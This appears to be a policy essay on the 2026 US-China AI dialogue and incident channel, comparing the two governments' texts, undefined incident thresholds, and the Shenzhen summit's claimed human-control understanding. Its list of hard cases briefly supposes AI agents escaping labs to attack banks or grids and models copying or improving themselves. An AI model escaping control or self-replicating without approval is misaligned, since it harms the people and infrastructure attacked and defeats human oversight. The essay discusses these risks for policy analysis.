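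Trade negotiators did much of the preparation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the mid-September AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Bessent used these meetings to press for an incident channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Trade negotiators see each other often and have their leaders' attention. But they do not run cyber defenses, and a finance ministry is poorly placed to handle an emergency call when AI agents are attacking a power grid.

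### Two texts of one agreement

Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. The White House released its account of the results late on Friday night in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing released its own on Saturday through Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' sentences on AI together. They are nearly identical, but the small differences could cause trouble.

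| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

A delegation that arrived in mid-November would be on time under the Chinese text but arguably late under the American one. The word "exchange" is also vague. A conversation between Bessent and a Chinese vice premier might count as one, so it is hard to say whether the dialogue has taken place.

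The difference in what the two governments call the technology matters more. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", and a few days later Trump ordered his government to do so. Beijing's text used "AI" throughout. Asked about the new term, the Chinese foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice. *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (CNA, 2026) uses "respects" in its headline, but neither phrase amounts to agreement. Someone who compared the two texts might think that Beijing had broken its word within a day.

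After listing eight numbered results, Xinhua added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Asia Times had expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda, but it does not appear in Xinhua's list, so the two countries seem to have made no progress on their dispute over distillation.

### What counts as an incident

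Neither government has publicly defined an AI incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each country would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that each side should be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents with its own models.

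Some cases are easy, such as AI agents that escape from an American lab and attack a Chinese bank. Others are much harder:

- A model escapes from a test inside a lab, and engineers stop it before it reaches the internet.
- Criminals in a third country use a Chinese open-weight model in an attack. The developer may not know that it has happened.
- State hackers use an American model against American companies, as Anthropic said a Chinese group did in 2025.
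- A lab's new model turns out to be far more capable than anyone expected, and nothing goes wrong.

The last is what a rival would most want to know, and it is not an incident in any ordinary sense of the word.

Washington and Beijing can use a hotline to warn each other of an AI incident only if someone tells them about it first. California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical incidents is far too slow for that.

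An undefined channel can even make things worse. Suppose AI agents from the United States attack Chinese computers, and a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the attack was deliberate. Washington would send a notice after 60% of accidents and, as a cover story, after 30% of deliberate attacks. If a notice arrives, the analyst should lower the estimate to 11%. If none arrives, the analyst should raise it to 30%. Without a channel, the analyst would not have expected a notice, and the estimate would have stayed at 20%.

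Officials who innocently fail to send a notice either did not think the event qualified or did not hear of it in time. Agreeing on which events qualify and what a notice must contain would reduce these failures. If a notice had to include technical details that helped the victim stop the attack, a deliberate attacker would rarely send one. If only 5% of deliberate attacks produced such a notice, receiving one would lower the analyst's estimate of the probability that the attack was deliberate to 2%.

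### The call that China declined

A channel also helps only if both sides are willing to use it. On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The two defense ministries had had a telephone link since 2008, but China declined the call. Its defense ministry later said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for one.

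The balloon was a small example of the problem of judging intent. Beijing said it was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course, while Washington said it was built for spying. The Pentagon later concluded that it had collected no intelligence while crossing the United States. A call probably would not have settled the argument, but the two countries had installed the link for occasions like this.

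American officials had also struggled to reach Chinese ones in 2001, after a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided. In August 2022, Beijing canceled several kinds of military talks to punish Washington for House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the two presidents did not agree to restore them until November 2023. China has treated communication as something it can withdraw when it is angry, which makes a channel least reliable in a crisis.

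An AI alert might fare a little better than Austin's request. He was asking an aggrieved government to talk, and agreeing could have looked like forgiveness. If a government sends a written warning about its own runaway model, the other government only has to read it. Technical staff could exchange such warnings without a minister's approval, if both governments let them, and could practice on minor incidents first. But AI agents can do a lot of damage in an hour, and a Chinese duty officer who needs a superior's permission to reply may not get it in time.

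### What happened in Shenzhen

On November 19, Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent had prepared for the meeting with a speech on November 10. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the new dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He did not commit to slowing AI down.

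After the meeting Trump spoke of joint guardrails, although he had been reluctant to add any in September. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he and Xi talked about superintelligence with great interest but did not discuss what it meant. Given the new American name, they may have been talking about all AI, or each may have meant something different.

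Bessent described a firmer result the next day. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he counted the leaders' agreement on human involvement in military decisions among the main achievements of the trip. In one interview he worded the agreement two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A ship's defenses that fire automatically at an incoming missile would break the first, broader rule but might satisfy the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it would cover an officer who approved a list of a thousand targets without reading it.

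The Chinese account contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". This is a general wish that does not mention weapons. Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" for Xi's remarks but "super intelligence" for Trump's.

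Bessent may have described a friendly conversation as an agreement, or Beijing may have preferred not to publish a promise about its army. Both governments published the nuclear commitment after Lima, so for now it deserves more weight than the Shenzhen one. On November 28, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

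The United States had also tightened its limits on AI chips just before the summit. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. An official in Beijing would probably see them as better evidence of American intentions than anything Trump said at the two-day summit.

### Accidents and weapons, but not aims

Most of these steps deal with accidents or weapons. They do little to help either government tell a commercial buildout from a crash program.

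| Step | What it covers | Help in recognizing a crash program |
|---|---|---|
| Lima statement | Nuclear launch decisions | None |
| Incident channel | Accidents, and perhaps attacks that look deliberate | Very little |
| Sharing test methods | Models that are close to release | Some evidence of care, little of aims |
| Shenzhen understanding | Military operations | None |
| The dialogue | Whatever the two governments choose to raise | Potentially useful |

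Joining the dialogue is almost no evidence that a government has peaceful aims. If 95% of governments without a crash program would join and 85% of those with one would too, an analyst who saw a government join should lower the estimated chance that it has a crash program only from 5% to 4.5%. Sharing test methods is more promising. An American who learned that Chinese labs tested carefully for loss of control would have less reason to hurry, but those tests might not cover a secret program's models if nobody meant to release them.

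The dialogue could do more if officials used it to ask about the signs that worry them. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". He could ask his Chinese counterparts how they decide who gets the best chips, and they could ask him what the Genesis Mission is for and who will use Stargate's data centers. Neither government has announced that it will discuss these questions or give notice of large training runs.

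At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group of scientists that included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Such a rule would apply directly to an intelligence explosion and to what each country suspects the other of attempting. The two governments have not adopted a similar rule.

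### How far to go

The White House has set a limit on where the talks may lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported diplomacy on AI but wrote in a post quoted by Stan that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected "a globalist scheme of control". At the Shenzhen summit Trump again opposed global rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The United States can consistently seek guardrails with China while opposing them from the United Nations. But in the week after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, so Chinese officials may reasonably wonder whether US policy is to cooperate with them on safety.

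China prefers larger forums to bilateral talks. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Such a body would give many developing countries the access to AI and the say in its rules that they want. China would also have more support there than in talks with the United States alone.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, see the proposed organization as a way for Beijing to write the rules. They argue that American companies would obey an agreement because courts would enforce it, while the Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind and would gain from anything that slowed the leader. They disclose that Claude, an American model, wrote most of the part of their article attacking the organization.

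Their point about unequal enforcement is serious, and China's record partly supports it. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not hack companies to steal commercial secrets. The security firm FireEye saw such intrusions fall, although the decline had begun before the promise, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The argument about slowing the leader fits recent events less well, since Beijing attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Cheating is also a much smaller danger with an incident channel than with limits, as long as Washington does not come to depend on China to report incidents.

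Supporters of small steps hope these will lead to larger ones. Fudan University's AI governance center (Fudan University, 2026) wrote after the May summit that the leaders had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. Bessent, who is not soft on China, expects the need for joint risk management to grow as AI advances. Qing Yuan's article in *Qiushi* recommended starting with less sensitive subjects. Experience so far is not very encouraging, because 28 months passed between Geneva and the talks of September 2026, too long for meetings to become routine. Trump and Xi intend to meet again at the G20 summit in the United States in mid-December, where they could at least define an incident and decide who will take calls about one.
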